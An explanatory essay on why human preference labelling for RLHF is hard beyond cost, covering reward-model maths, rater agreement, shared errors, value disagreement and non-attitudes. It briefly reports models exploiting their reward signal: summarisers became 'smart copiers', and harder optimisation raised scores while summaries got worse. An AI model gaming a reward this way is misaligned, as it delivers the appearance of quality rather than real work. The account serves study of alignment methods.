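# Obstacles other than cost to collecting very large numbers of human judgements for AI training

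## How human judgements train an AI model

Companies that build AI models train them partly on people's judgements of what the models produce. Usually a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer gathers thousands or millions of these choices, trains a second model to predict them, and then adjusts the first model until the second scores its answers highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers showed in 2017 that it worked on video games and simulated robots, and applied it to text in 2019. It is now a standard stage in building a chatbot.

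A rater is a person who makes judgements, and a label is one recorded judgement. A comparison is a label that picks the better of two outputs. A campaign is an organised effort to collect labels over weeks or months under one set of instructions. Campaigns are expensive. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives about $500,000 as the price of a smaller contract. But even a developer with unlimited money would have trouble, because raters disagree with one another and with their own earlier answers. They tire, some stop trying or pass the work to an AI, and on hard tasks many cannot tell which answer is right. Over a long campaign, both their standards and the model they are judging change.

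### One comparison, from prompt to update

Developers ask for human judgements because people can often recognise a good answer, even though nobody can write down a formula for one. Lambert notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

Before raters are involved, the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, and it has usually been trained further on example answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started with such models and trained them to summarise Reddit posts. In one post printed in the paper, a 20-year-old man wants tips for his first ever date, which will be at the beach. One model's summary mentions that he will cycle there and that he is nervous and excited. Another model's summary omits those details but includes that he met the girl a few days ago.

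Suppose a rater sees these two summaries, labelled A and B, and is asked which more faithfully conveys the post to somebody who can read only the summary. The rater has to decide whether the cycling matters more than how recently the two of them met, and picks A. The database then stores the post, the two summaries and the letter A, but not the reason for the choice and often not the strength of the preference. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers handle such data, quotes Anthropic's 2022 method, in which the company dropped comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave all the rest equal weight. Both answers in a comparison may be wrong, since the rater only picks the better of the two.

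The next step is the reward model, which predicts how people would score an output. Developers typically build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, so that it produces a single number where it used to produce a next word. To get from these numbers to choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a scale. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs, then

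P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.5 and summary B a score of 0.5. Then r_B − r_A is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a person prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

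Training minimises the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. Less expected choices lead to larger corrections. A vote for A widens the gap between the two scores in proportion to 0.27, and a vote for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If 73 raters in 100 choose A and 27 choose B, the corrections cancel and the gap stays at 1.

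So the basic formula turns disagreement among raters into a small gap between scores, without recording the cause. The two summaries may be close in quality, or a quarter of the raters may have been clicking at random or may want something different from a summary.

Researchers have addressed this in various ways. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the gap. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) goes further, reanalysing about 177,000 of the summary comparisons that Stiennon's team released. Its model gives each rater a separate multiplier on the gap in quality, plus a constant that can account for a tendency to prefer whichever summary came first. The rater in the example would choose A 88% of the time with a multiplier of 2 and 62% of the time with a multiplier of one half, whereas plain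 Bradley-Terry would predict the same probability for both.

After this the raters drop out for a while. The language model writes summaries of new posts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues optimised the following quantity for each summary:

R = r − β log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

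Here r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If the new model is 20 times as likely as the original to write some summary, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.05 that summary loses 0.15 points. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what raters have seen. When the team optimised harder against an early reward model, raters liked the summaries more at first and then less, until higher scores corresponded to worse summaries.

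Each label therefore affects the scores of many outputs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a summariser with 60,000 labels and two million scored outputs, or about 33 outputs for every label. Any habit the raters had, good or bad, influenced all of those scores.

### From 700 labels to millions

The early campaigns were small. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips from Atari games and simulated robots. The contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and typically took three to five seconds to judge a pair. Each robot task used 700 labels and each Atari game 5,500, which took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers themselves provided 900 labels in under an hour to train a one-legged robot to do backflips,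 a task with no ready-made reward. They estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

Text needed more judgements. Ziegler and colleagues found that 5,000 labels were enough to give a language model's stories a cheerful or a descriptive style, but they used 60,000 for summaries. The public dataset from Stiennon and colleagues a year later has 64,832 comparisons, and the training set took thousands of hours of raters' time. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches for *Llama 2* (2023). Nobody outside the companies knows the totals for the newest models, or how many of the labels come from people. Some headcounts have leaked, though. An internal document described by Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, puts the number of contractors on some OpenAI projects at more than ten thousand.

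*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published in September by the news site 404 Media, describes a current campaign in which OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading what real people type into ChatGPT. Cox had seen the project's instruction guides, chat channels and rating system. A rater picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, which can be a whole conversation. Above the prompt there is sometimes a summary of what the same user has asked for before and, in some cases, where that user lives. The rater writes down what they think the user wants, then scores and criticises a set of replies that ChatGPT generated. According to the guide, replies should show an understanding of the user's intent, help accurately, and be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Raters are also supposed to steer the model away from flattery and from presenting itself as human.

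Rating a response to a user is different from judging whether a robot has fallen over. Only the user knows what they meant, and the rater cannot ask them. How warm the response should be probably depends on who is asking and who is judging.

Privacy and consent also limit which user prompts a company can use, whatever its budget. Usernames are removed before raters see the prompts, and OpenAI runs a filter to remove personal details, though it admits that the filter misses some. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites a European court ruling of September 2025 that requires a company to inform people when it collects their data. Anthropic also uses human review, but only for users who turn on the setting that allows it.

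At four minutes each, a million comparisons would take about 66,700 hours, or 33 years of work for one person working roughly 2,000 hours a year. Four minutes is an assumption, but a sensible one for text. At that pace, the 64,832 summary comparisons would take about 4,300 hours, which fits the "thousands" of hours that the researchers reported. Most of the time goes to reading, since a million comparisons at four seconds each, the pace of the 2017 experiments, would take only 1,100 hours.

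For a large developer, 66,700 hours is not much. Ten thousand raters could do the work in less than seven hours each. At $50 an hour, the wages would be $3.3 million.

### What a bigger budget leaves open

A developer that divides the work among ten thousand people has to find them and get them to do the same task in the same way. According to Lambert, the companies that supply raters are short of people they can organise well, and developers have to book work in mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Higher pay should ease these problems over time, but developers would still have to decide whose judgements to use. Users, specialists and full-time contractors may each prefer a different answer, and the reward model will learn the preferences of whichever group did the labelling.

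Maintaining quality is another obstacle. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Going from 65,000 comparisons to a million is about four doublings, which might add four or five points if the trend held. More labels can help even beyond that scale, since *Llama 2*'s reward models were still improving at the end of a much larger campaign. But Stiennon and colleagues got their good data by writing detailed instructions, answering raters' questions in a shared chat room, giving them regular feedback and continually checking whether raters' choices matched the researchers' own. Their paper thanks 36 of its contractors by name. The same few researchers probably couldn't do this for ten thousand people, and if they handed the job to supervisors, the supervisors would need training and checking as well.

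They took this trouble because of a problem the year before, when Ziegler and colleagues told raters to mark down inaccurate summaries but did not tell them to mark down copying. The trained models became "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred the results to summaries written by people, though not to the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were using copying as a quick test of accuracy, assuming that any sentence taken from the article must be right. Another 60,000 labels from the same people under the same instructions would have taught the model to copy more reliably. Favouring copied text was a shared error, a mistake that many raters make in the same direction. Averaging over more raters removes mistakes that point in different directions, but it does not remove a shared error.

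People sometimes disagree about which reply is better without any of them making a mistake. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-examined part of a public set of Anthropic's comparisons to find out why people disagreed about certain items. In 28% of the low-agreement cases the question was subjective, such as a request for travel tips from someone who had given no details about themselves. In 29% people applied different criteria, with some wanting a direct answer and others a follow-up question. In the largest group, 37%, they had the same criteria but different thresholds. For instance, they might agree that two replies both gave poor advice on meeting new people, while some of them still gave one reply credit for its wording. The exact percentages are only a rough guide, because the sample comes from a single dataset and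 sorting the cases required judgement. Still, carelessness explains very little of this disagreement. A developer can write longer instructions or a rubric (a list of criteria to score against), or hand the labelling to an AI, but somebody still has to choose the criteria and set the thresholds.

### Measuring agreement

Without an answer key, the usual check on raters is to compare their labels. Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same item the same label. Self-agreement is how often one rater gives the same item the same label on a second occasion. A rater who remembers an item may just repeat the old answer, so measuring self-agreement requires keeping raters from recognizing the repeated items. In a medical study, *Magnetic Resonance Imaging Interpretation in Patients with Sciatica*, three readers judged a tenth of their scans again at least two months later,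 without knowing they had seen them before.

Raw percentages can mislead, because people agree by luck. Two raters who toss coins will agree on half of all comparisons. Kappa is a correction for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. It can be low even when raters agree on most items. If two raters each choose A 90% of the time, by chance they would both choose A on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both choose B on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 85% of items, kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

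Two raters each choose B on 20 of 200 items, and they agree on 170 items overall. They both choose A on 165 of these and both choose B on only 5, when about 2 would be expected by chance. If the goal was to find the cases where B is better, the raters agree on only 5 of the 20 that each one picked.

Real data can be even more lopsided. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 sets of medical records. On one item they reached 97% agreement but a kappa of only 0.027, using a version of the statistic for more than two raters, because nearly all the answers were the same. It would be unfair to conclude that the raters were guessing, since kappa can understate agreement when answers are this skewed. Percentages can overstate it, so *Assessing human–nature connection*, a study of a tool for auditing wetlands,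 reports both figures. The rules of thumb that call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial" are based on opinion.

Comparisons of AI outputs are less prone to skew if the developer shuffles which output appears first, because each position then tends to win about half the time. Labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" are more prone to it when nearly everything is safe. Chance agreement also depends on the number of options. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts. Random guessing would give 25%, so their kappa was about 0.47. With only two texts to choose from, 60% agreement would give a kappa of 0.2.

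Raters can also agree closely on wrong labels. If two raters both reward copied sentences, their kappa will be high, and a reward model trained on their labels will give copied sentences high scores.

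## Is disagreement between raters noise or information?

If 100 people split 73 to 27 over the two beach-date summaries, some may have made a mistake, some may want something different from a summary, and some may have had no opinion until they had to give one.

Even a developer with unlimited money would need to respond differently to each cause of disagreement. If raters disagree because of slips, the developer needs more labels. If their tastes differ, the developer needs to record who gave which label and decide whom to please. If they are making up answers on the spot, the developer needs to change or drop the questions, because more labels of the same kind won't help much.

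### Errors that cancel out

RLHF usually treats disagreement as noise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the assumption that, for any prompt, people prefer one response to another with a fixed probability, that each label is a noisy sample of this probability, and that enough labels will recover it.

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of independent voters, each more often right than wrong, becomes nearly certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If five independent raters are each right 70% of the time, all five are right on 16.8% of items (0.7⁵), exactly four on 36.0% (5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3) and exactly three on 30.9% (10 × 0.7³ × 0.3²), so the majority is right 84% of the time. With 11 such raters the figure is 92%, and with 25 it is 98%.

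A developer can do better than counting votes by working out which raters to trust. The difficulty is circular, since grading the raters requires the right answers and finding the right answers requires knowing who is reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this for medical records, where nobody knew the patient's true response. Their method estimates both things at once, by alternating between them:

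1. Start with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional answers, and estimate how often that rater says A when A is right, and how often when B is right.
3. Go back to the items. For each possible answer, multiply how common that answer is overall by the probability that each rater would have given the label they gave if it were right. Rescale the results to add up to 100%.
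4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting uncertain answers fractionally, until the numbers settle.

Suppose the method currently estimates that one rater is 90% accurate and two others are 60% accurate, and that A and B are equally common. The first rater says A and the other two say B. If A is right, the probability of these labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is right, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. So the probability that A is right is 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, although two of the three raters chose B. In the next round, the first rater gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer on this item, and the other two get 0.2 each.

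One of several variants, described in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018), gives each rater a single error rate, whatever the true answer. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes another that also estimates each item's difficulty, so that a mistake on an easy item counts more against the rater.

Two raters are too few for the basic method. On a two-way choice, it has to estimate five unknowns (how often option A is right, and two error rates per rater), but two raters' labels form only four patterns, which give three independent proportions. Three raters give seven proportions for seven unknowns. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) confirms that three raters are enough if each one's labels carry some information and their errors are independent given the right answer.

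Dawid-Skene can be a useful improvement on majority voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, five expert and seven mediocre, with three labels per item. Majority voting recovered 85.4% of the right answers and Dawid-Skene 88.7%. In another simulation, where raters' errors depended on which answer was right, the figures were 79.4% and 88.1%. The simulated raters made their errors independently, as Dawid-Skene requires.

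Most training data has too few labels per comparison for any of this, but a reward model pools evidence across many items, so it can tolerate individual labels being wrong. Suppose that a share p of people prefer A, and that a random fraction e of labels get flipped to the opposite answer. The share of labels for A is then

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

With p at 73% and e at 20%, 64% of the labels favour A. The margin over an even split shrinks from 23 points to 14, but A stays ahead for any flip rate e below one half. The developer loses precision, however. Random error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a margin 0.6 times as large takes about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels. In general the multiplier is roughly 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.6 for a flip rate of 10%, 6 for 30% and 25 for 40%.

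Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved a bound of this form for a method that trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They also corrected for a side effect of flipped labels, which preserve the order of outputs but distort the gaps between their scores. At a flip rate of 20%, a gap of 1 between two Bradley-Terry scores shrinks to 0.57, and a gap of 3 shrinks to 1.2. The correction takes (1 − e) times the loss for the label as given, subtracts e times the loss for the opposite label, and divides by 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate. On average, the result equals the loss on clean labels. The correction requires an estimate of e and assumes that e is the same for every comparison.

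Carelessness fits the same formula. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless label as a coin toss. A rater who tosses a coin on 40% of items gives the opposite of their considered answer on 20%. The paper cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. At a noise rate of 20%, the $3.3 million wage bill for a million comparisons would become about $9 million. A large developer can pay that, so money would solve the problem if all disagreement were of this kind.

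### Errors that raters share

This arithmetic fails when raters make the same mistakes. For example, each rater might be right 90% of the time on four fifths of the items but only 30% of the time on the rest, perhaps because a wrong answer there sounds convincing. One rater is then right on 78% of items overall, and a majority vote of five is right on 82.6%. Adding more raters lowers accuracy, to 81.5% with eleven and just over 80% with 25. As the number grows, accuracy approaches 80%, because the majority gets almost every ordinary item right and almost every deceptive one wrong. If errors had been independent, with the same 78% accuracy on every item, five raters would have reached 93%.

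*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that, as raters are added, the majority's error rate approaches the share of items on which a typical rater is more likely to be wrong than right. Shared influences that never push accuracy below one half are less serious, because they slow the convergence without changing the limit.

A standard formula puts a number on the slowing. If the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ, then n raters are worth

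n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, in the sense that their average vote varies as much from item to item. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 raters are worth 100/20.8, or about five, and no number of them is worth more than five. The formula can be too kind, though. In the example with the deceptive items the correlation is about 0.34, so 100 raters are worth roughly three. Three independent raters with 78% accuracy would reach 88%, while the real crowd is stuck at 80%.

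Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that ten human raters were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on questions about whether one sentence follows from another and which of two explanations is more plausible. This implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.17 between the raters' errors. The true correlation is probably higher, because Kohli took the majority answer of 100 raters as correct and so did not count mistakes that most of them made.

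Dawid-Skene does not correct for raters who share errors, because it assumes their errors are independent. Suppose a rater with 70% accuracy chooses A, and two raters with 65% accuracy choose B, but those two always give the same answer because they learned the task from the same supervisor. Treating all three as independent gives B a 60% probability, while counting the pair as one opinion gives A a 56% probability. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a method given every judge's accuracy still picks the less likely label because it assumes independence. In Kohli's tests on nine AI judges with correlated errors, Dawid-Skene got 70.7% of one set of questions right, compared with 72.0% for majority voting. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

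Dawid-Skene also has to assume that raters are right more often than wrong, because raters who are right 70% of the time produce the same labels as raters who are right 30% of the time when the true answers are reversed. If most raters reward copied sentences, as they did for Ziegler and colleagues, the method will label copying as correct and the few raters who mark it down as unreliable. Spending more to hire raters with different backgrounds can help, because their mistakes may differ, but only if somebody has noticed that the current raters share a mistake.

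### Differences that are not errors

Dawid-Skene also assumes that each item has a right answer. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer short replies and 40% always prefer long ones. The method will label the short reply correct every time, estimate that the other 40% of raters are almost always wrong, and count their votes for long replies as evidence for short ones.

Researchers who object to treating disagreement as noise see it as a record of what different people want. Barbara Plank, who studies language processing, argued in 2022 that variation in human labels should be taken seriously, and in 2024 Sorensen and colleagues called for "pluralistic" AI that can serve people with different values. The PRISM dataset, also from 2024, was an attempt to collect evidence of these differences. According to *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), it covers 1,500 people from 75 countries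 and shows that preferences about AI responses depend on the person and the context.

The most direct evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which examined the individual labels in two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Leaving aside cases where raters were split only between a tie and a slight preference, they disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who thought it significantly better.

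Zhang and colleagues read samples of these pairs to find out why raters disagreed. Length was a factor in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and the other wrote 53. Formatting was a factor in 20% and 32% of cases, respectively, and an ambiguous request in 20% and 22%. Outright errors in a response were a factor in only 14% and 24%. The categories overlap because a disagreement can have several causes.

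These figures fit Yeh and colleagues' finding that carelessness explains little. But Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the responses, without asking the raters, and when three of them independently coded the same cases, their kappa was only about 0.6. A disagreement over length is also ambiguous. One rater may want more detail, while another picks the longer answer because it seems to have taken more work. The second rater is making a mistake that closer reading would probably correct.

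Whatever the cause of disagreement, Zhang and colleagues found that reward models represent it poorly. A split among raters should produce a small gap between scores, but the reward models they tested were about as decisive on pairs that divided the raters as on pairs where the raters agreed. One large public reward model gave the response it favoured an average probability of 84% when people agreed on a winner, and 76% when most people called the pair a tie. Training on every label instead of the majority's choice did not fix this. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response was better at identifying the divisive pairs.

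Evidence that the divisions follow people's values is weaker. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Many of the prompts were borderline, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, and more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. Yet all the demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model allowed traits to interact, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues reasonably reply that the effect is systematic, and that most of the variance was bound to lie between prompts because they had chosen prompts of very different severity. They also found that adapting safety models to individual raters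 improved predictions, so people do differ in stable ways, even if the usual questionnaires capture little of how. A developer could not capture these differences just by recruiting the right mix of ages and political views.

Part of the apparent conflict between raters comes from forcing them to choose one response. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. In 79% of cases, at least two responses won majority approval, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most raters accepted. But this figure is weak evidence on its own, because raters accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would have produced about 80%. The raters' written justifications are more persuasive. Asked when Malaysia became independent, a person could reasonably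 accept 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

### How pooled comparisons choose a winner

If raters have different values, a single reward model has to combine those values somehow. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data, including who the rater is. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled comparisons ranks outputs in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by its average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

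Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each answer wins.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B wins, although 60% of people prefer A to B. This may be a good outcome, since nobody ranks B last and 40% of people rank A last. But no one at the company chose this rule, and its result can depend on an option that is nobody's favourite. If the model had never generated C, A would have won by 60 to 40. The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the majority falsely reported their ranking as A, C, B, then B's average would drop to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%.

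Siththaranjan and colleagues compared this with a more familiar standard, the average benefit to everyone. The two rankings agree if people's deviations from the average follow the same pattern for every answer. They can differ when a minority cares much more than the majority. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, where most users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If reading about the grant makes the 80% of users who don't need it worse off by one unit each and the other 20% better off by ten units each, the average person gains 1.2 units, but the answer that leaves out the grant wins 80% of comparisons.

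Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit across people from comparisons alone, even with an unlimited supply, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Asking for ratings would supply some of that information, but one person's 80 may not mean the same as another's.

They found an example in Anthropic's public comparisons, which come in two halves, one labelled for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. Pooling them hides which instruction a rater was following. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer in 4% of cases, one trained on the helpfulness labels in 52%, and one trained on both in 25%. They also trained a model on both sets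 that predicts a distribution of scores, and judged each answer by the low end of its distribution, which penalises answers that are good by one standard and bad by the other. This cut the rate from 25% to 13%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard pooled model.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Both sides of this argument assume that raters have preferences to report. Survey researchers have doubted this since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same policy questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many people seemed to be answering at random. Converse concluded that they had no attitude on the matter and answered because someone had asked. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes.

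In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme possibility: people often construct a preference when asked, out of whatever considerations come to mind. Experiments had shown that they may choose one option over another and then give the rejected option a higher rating, or react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate. A constructed preference carries some information about what the person cares about, but it depends on wording, order and context.

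Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to RLHF in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that developers should check whether a label reflects a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They sort responses into four types. In each of the table's examples, which come from PRISM, the same person scored the same reply to the same prompt on different occasions.

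| Type of response | Example | Scores out of 100 | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference exists | A routine greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: formed on the spot | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the task misfired | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
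| Genuine preference, which may still be unsettled | Agreement with a user's claim about people who lead insurrections | 63 and 85 | Train on it |

The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave identical replies scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are in general, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent answers. The classification also depended on their judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. PRISM's raters scored replies within conversations, and some may have been reacting to what came before.

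The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is unclear. The main text reports differences of at least 15 points in 19.9% of 683 pairs of near-identical items. An appendix that applies the same threshold to 43,933 pairs gives 54.9%.

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs and judged three to be the same request in different words. On those three, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. On the other four pairs, where one prompt was meant to be worse, 7.9% of the paired ratings put the two prompts in the wrong order by more than 15 points.

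Seven pairs are very few, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. At least one of those decisions is questionable. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app count as equivalent, although only one includes the words "without exploiting them". In another pair, about self-injury, the researchers treated a similar statement of good intentions as a real difference. In a follow-up survey, two of the 15 participants (about 13%) gave clearly different scores to equivalent prompts.

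Filtering out inconsistent raters seems to flip the majority's verdict on harm for about 11% of prompts, rather than the 18.6% the paper claims. The researchers computed a ratio for each rater by dividing how much the person's scores varied within a topic by how much they varied across random sets of prompts. Raters with below-median ratios, whom the paper treats as the consistent half, gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers then drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when only the consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the inconsistent half did. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, but only the first result comes from filtering out inconsistent raters, and it requires discarding half the raters.

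The ratio is also a doubtful measure of consistency. Prompts on the same topic can range from harmless to dangerous, so an attentive rater should score them differently. A rater who condemns everything on a topic will look consistent and give high harm scores, which could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Without an answer key, there is no way to tell whether the flipped verdicts were improvements, and Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering improves reward models. Their result does show that the verdicts of five-person panels depend a good deal on who is on the panel. They also found that traits such as age, education and politics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not avoid it by choosing raters by those traits.

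Economists reply that random-utility models, such as Bradley-Terry, do not require people to have fixed preferences. If a person picks A in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn it as a small gap in reward. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but object that such models cannot distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a response to wording and order that the AI should not learn.

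For a developer with money, one part of that objection is more serious than the other. In a comparison, people with no opinion who pick at random shrink the margin, as in the flip arithmetic, and more labels make up for it. Suppose that 40 of the 100 people who compared the two summaries had no view and split evenly. Then 53 of the remaining 60 preferred A, a much stronger consensus than 73 to 27. Random non-attitudes do more damage when a developer tries to learn each person's tastes, because the model will fit personal preferences that don't exist. Effects of wording and order are worse because they push many people the same way, as shared errors do. On the reactor prompts, the average harm score fell from 80 to 65 when the wording changed. Ten times as many raters would have measured that difference more precisely without removing it.

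### Asking the same person twice

With one label per person, the competing explanations of a 73–27 split can fit the data equally well. They differ in how often people would repeat their choice if they judged the same pair again after forgetting their first answer. If everyone leans slightly towards A and picks it with a probability of 73%, people will repeat their choice 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). If 73% of people firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B, they will repeat it every time. If 60% have firm views and the other 40% toss a coin, the figure is 80%. A real group could mix all three patterns, so separating them takes several repeats and many items.

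Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. For a job with 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. Rewording some items and reversing the order of the responses would test whether presentation affects people's judgements.

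Asking raters the same question again cannot detect every problem. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will give the same answers next month, so their disagreement will look like a difference in values when it is a difference in how they read the instructions. The developer has to interview raters about what they thought the question meant to find this out. Repetition also doesn't expose shared errors, since raters who mistake copying for accuracy today will probably do so again.

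## Should people be helped to judge, or should AI judge for them?

Repeating items and interviewing raters can show a developer that its labels are poor, but the developer still has to get better ones. To get them, researchers have proposed either giving human judges help, mostly from AI, or having machines do most of the judging under rules that people set.

Both approaches respond to a problem that the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. AI models keep taking on harder tasks, but people's ability to evaluate those tasks does not keep up. Leike expects RLHF to start failing once the tasks are too hard for raters to evaluate reliably. Some of the same people developed both approaches. Amanda Askell, for example, co-wrote the 2019 paper that called for research into human judges and the 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, which replaces many human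 labels with a model's.

### The case for helping raters

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argued that many open questions about training AI on human judgement are questions about people. Raters may answer wrongly because they are biased or lack knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for instance, requires knowledge of both medicine and law. Some problems, such as designing the best transit system, are too big for anyone to think through. Irving and Askell still believe the questions raters face have right answers, which are roughly what a person would say if they had unlimited time and all the relevant knowledge, and had their biases pointed out to them.

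Researchers have to find out by experiment how close real people can get to those answers. Models in 2019 were too weak to argue in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the AI's part as well. They expected the results to last even if the algorithms changed, because people would not.

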